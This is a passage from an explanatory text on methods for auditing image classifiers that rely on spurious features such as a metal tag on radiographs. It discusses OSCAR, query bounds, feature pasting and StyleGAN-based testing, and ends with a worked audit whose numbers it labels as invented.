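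The p-values also call for caution, because OSCAR computes them by shuffling the regions 10,000 times, as if neighbouring regions were independent. Achara and colleagues made most of their maps with Grad-CAM, which for ResNet-50 produces only 7 by 7 values for an image of this size. Stretching these 49 values over a 16 by 16 grid of 256 regions adds no information, so the shuffling can make a correlation look more certain than it is.

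Intervening inside the networks provides firmer evidence. The researchers weakened the features in regions that OSCAR linked to sex and strengthened those in regions linked to the task. On CelebA, this raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. Moving the same weights to the wrong places left it at 21% on average, so the location mattered for faces. On CheXpert, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% for ResNet-50 and fell slightly for InceptionV3. The researchers used labelled images from the test set to choose the correction's strength, so an auditor would also need such images.

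OSCAR's main results use Grad-CAM, with further tests using LRP, so they don't show how well it would work with IG or SHAP maps. The images must also be roughly aligned, or the same region would contain an eye in one photograph and a wall in another. Above all, although OSCAR can locate evidence that people can't see, someone must first suspect the attribute and label it in enough images to train two extra models.

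### Sorting images by their shortcut

One list of ranks for a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) extends OSCAR by computing the partial correlation separately for each image. Each image gets one map of the regions that support the link with the attribute and another of the regions that support the link with the task. A program then finds recurring patterns in these pairs of maps. It can treat an image as a mixture of several patterns, so a radiograph may partly belong to two groups.

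The researchers used half of the test images to measure how often the network was wrong in each group, and then ranked the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of the images contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network, compared with 20% for a random choice. When they retrained the networks, only 26% to 53% of the selected images were selected again. An auditor can use the ranking to decide which images to inspect first, but the shortcut may not be the cause of an error in a high-risk image.

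Achara and colleagues also covered the regions that the maps linked to the attribute. If the networks' errors came from those regions, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups should have narrowed. With the maps for groups of images, the gap narrowed in only three of ten combinations of dataset and network. Covering the regions linked to the task usually did far more damage. They warn that covered images differ from those in the training data, so the results don't settle whether the maps were wrong. The extension mainly uses LRP and a version of it for transformers, and it still needs a known attribute.

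### Querying the model directly

The simplest intervention is to vary the suspected feature and rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs are enough if the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the feature.

Suppose that the output moves by $\varepsilon$ at some value of the feature. Because it can't jump, it must also have moved at nearby values, which form a stretch $2\varepsilon/L$ wide. A random value from a range of width $\delta$ falls in this stretch with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, so $n$ queries detect the dependence with probability

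$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the largest change is at the end of the range, only half the stretch lies inside it, and the factor of 2 disappears. A model that ignores the feature never causes a false alarm, because its output stays the same in every query.

For a single pixel with $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and an output change of 0.01, five queries detect the dependence with a probability of 92%. If $L$ is 100, the output can have a much narrower spike, and detecting the dependence with a probability of 90% takes about 575 queries. For ten pixels that vary independently, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries give a probability over 90% even with $L = 1$. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach can't cover every possible change to a tag of 100 pixels. An auditor can instead vary the brightness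 of the whole tag as one feature, but then learns nothing about how the network responds to the tag's shape.

The guarantee also requires a value for $L$, and the upper bounds on $L$ that can be proved for a large trained network are often too loose to be useful. Without a useful bound, a change in the output still proves dependence for that image, but a series of unchanged outputs is only evidence against it.

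### Removing and pasting the feature

For an audit, the effect of a whole tag usually matters more than the effect of small changes in its pixels. Removing the tag tests whether it is necessary for the prediction, and pasting it into other images tests whether it can change their predictions. The results can differ, as in the earlier example where either the lung or the tag was nearly enough for the prediction. An auditor who only removed the tag there could dismiss it as unimportant.

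Both edits can mislead. Removal has the usual problems of choosing a fill, while pasting covers whatever was underneath and adds an object with sharp edges. A network may react to any unfamiliar object, as Nauta and colleagues suspected theirs did. An auditor can measure this reaction by pasting a neutral patch of the same size, position and contrast. DeGrave and colleagues used random patches for the same purpose in their COVID-19 audit.

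Counterfactual Frequency tables, an earlier method by Hinns and Martens, combine editing with pooling. The method edits named segments in each image until the prediction changes, then counts how often each name was responsible across images. Some images get no explanation because no edit changes their predicted class. Hinns and Martens also report that simple edits such as blurring often work poorly with large modern networks.

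### Generating images that differ in one feature

Generative models can change properties of a photograph that an auditor can't change by cutting and pasting, such as the lighting. The Detect method, from *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026), uses StyleGAN, a network that produces images from lists of numbers called style vectors. Many of these numbers control one visible property each, such as glasses, skin colour or the direction of the light.

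Detect generates an image and estimates which of the numbers controlling that image most affect the classifier's score. It changes these numbers one at a time, generating a new image and measuring the change in score each time. A vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, then compares the images and classifies the altered property as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If the property is irrelevant but the score changed by more than a set threshold, Detect flags the property as spurious. In a classifier for glasses, changes to eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight lowered the classifier's confidence and sometimes reversed its decision.

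Unlike OSCAR, this search can find a property that nobody suspected. The images also look more natural than those with a pasted patch. But changing one number can alter several properties at once. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding glasses may also change the nearby shading or the shape of the eyebrows. If the generator learned from data where a tag always accompanied cloudy lungs, a single number might control both, and the test could not separate their effects.

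Detect also flags a property as spurious if a single pair of images crosses the threshold, which doesn't show how often the problem occurs. It measures only the target class's score, so in a network with one score per class, it could miss a tag that changes the prediction by lowering another class's score. And a generator can only vary features it has learned to generate. If it never reproduces a scanner's faint noise pattern, Detect can't test how the classifier responds to that pattern.

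### Testing where the correlation is broken

Testing the model on real images that break the usual correlation between the feature and the label avoids the artefacts of editing. However, low worst-group accuracy on these images doesn't show that the feature caused the errors, since patients without a tag may also have milder disease or come from a different hospital. Editing isolates the feature's effect, so the two tests complement each other.

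The rare combinations often contain very few images. With 20 images and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The more small groups an auditor compares, the more likely one is to have low accuracy by chance. The auditor should therefore report the size of each group and, if possible, confirm the lowest result on new images.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A pneumonia classifier was trained on radiographs from two hospitals. An auditor computes IG maps for 60 radiographs that the classifier labels as pneumonia, and in 34 of them a small metal tag in the upper left corner has the highest average attribution of any region. The auditor suspects that the classifier relies on the tag, but still has to test this because networks that don't rely on a spurious feature can produce such maps too.

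The auditor picks 200 radiographs of patients without pneumonia that have no tag and that the classifier gets right. One copy of each receives the tag, in its usual corner. Another receives a neutral patch, a piece of metal of the same size and brightness with a meaningless symbol. The results are:

| Prediction changes to pneumonia | Radiographs |
|---|---|
| With the tag and with the neutral patch | 6 |
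| Only with the tag | 52 |
| Only with the neutral patch | 2 |
| With neither | 140 |

The tag changes 58 of the 200 predictions (29%), and the neutral patch changes 8 (4%). The difference of 25 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 31 points. The classifier therefore responds to something specific about the tag, not just to any object in the corner. If the neutral patch had changed 55 predictions, the auditor could have concluded only that the classifier is easily disturbed.

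Next, the auditor measures accuracy on 2,000 unedited radiographs:

| Group | Radiographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, tag | 400 | 372 | 93% |
| Pneumonia, no tag | 100 | 61 | 61% |
| No pneumonia, tag | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| No pneumonia, no tag | 1,400 | 1,330 | 95% |

Overall accuracy is 92%, but accuracy in the worst group, pneumonia cases without a tag, is 61%, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

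The auditor pastes the tag onto those 100 radiographs to find out how much of this is due to the tag. Accuracy rises from 61% to 80%, compared with 62% when the neutral patch is used instead. The tag accounts for roughly 18 of the 32 points that separate the two pneumonia groups. The rest could come from milder disease in the patients without a tag, or from other signs of the hospital that the classifier has learned.

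The tag gives no information about the lungs, and the classifier would miss many cases of pneumonia at a clinic that doesn't use it, so this dependence is a fault. The developers cover the tags in the training images and retrain the classifier. When the auditor repeats the tests, pasting the tag changes only 9 of the 200 predictions, about as many as the neutral patch. But accuracy on pneumonia images without a tag has risen only to 66%, so the auditor has to look for another cause, starting with new maps of the cases that the classifier still misses.
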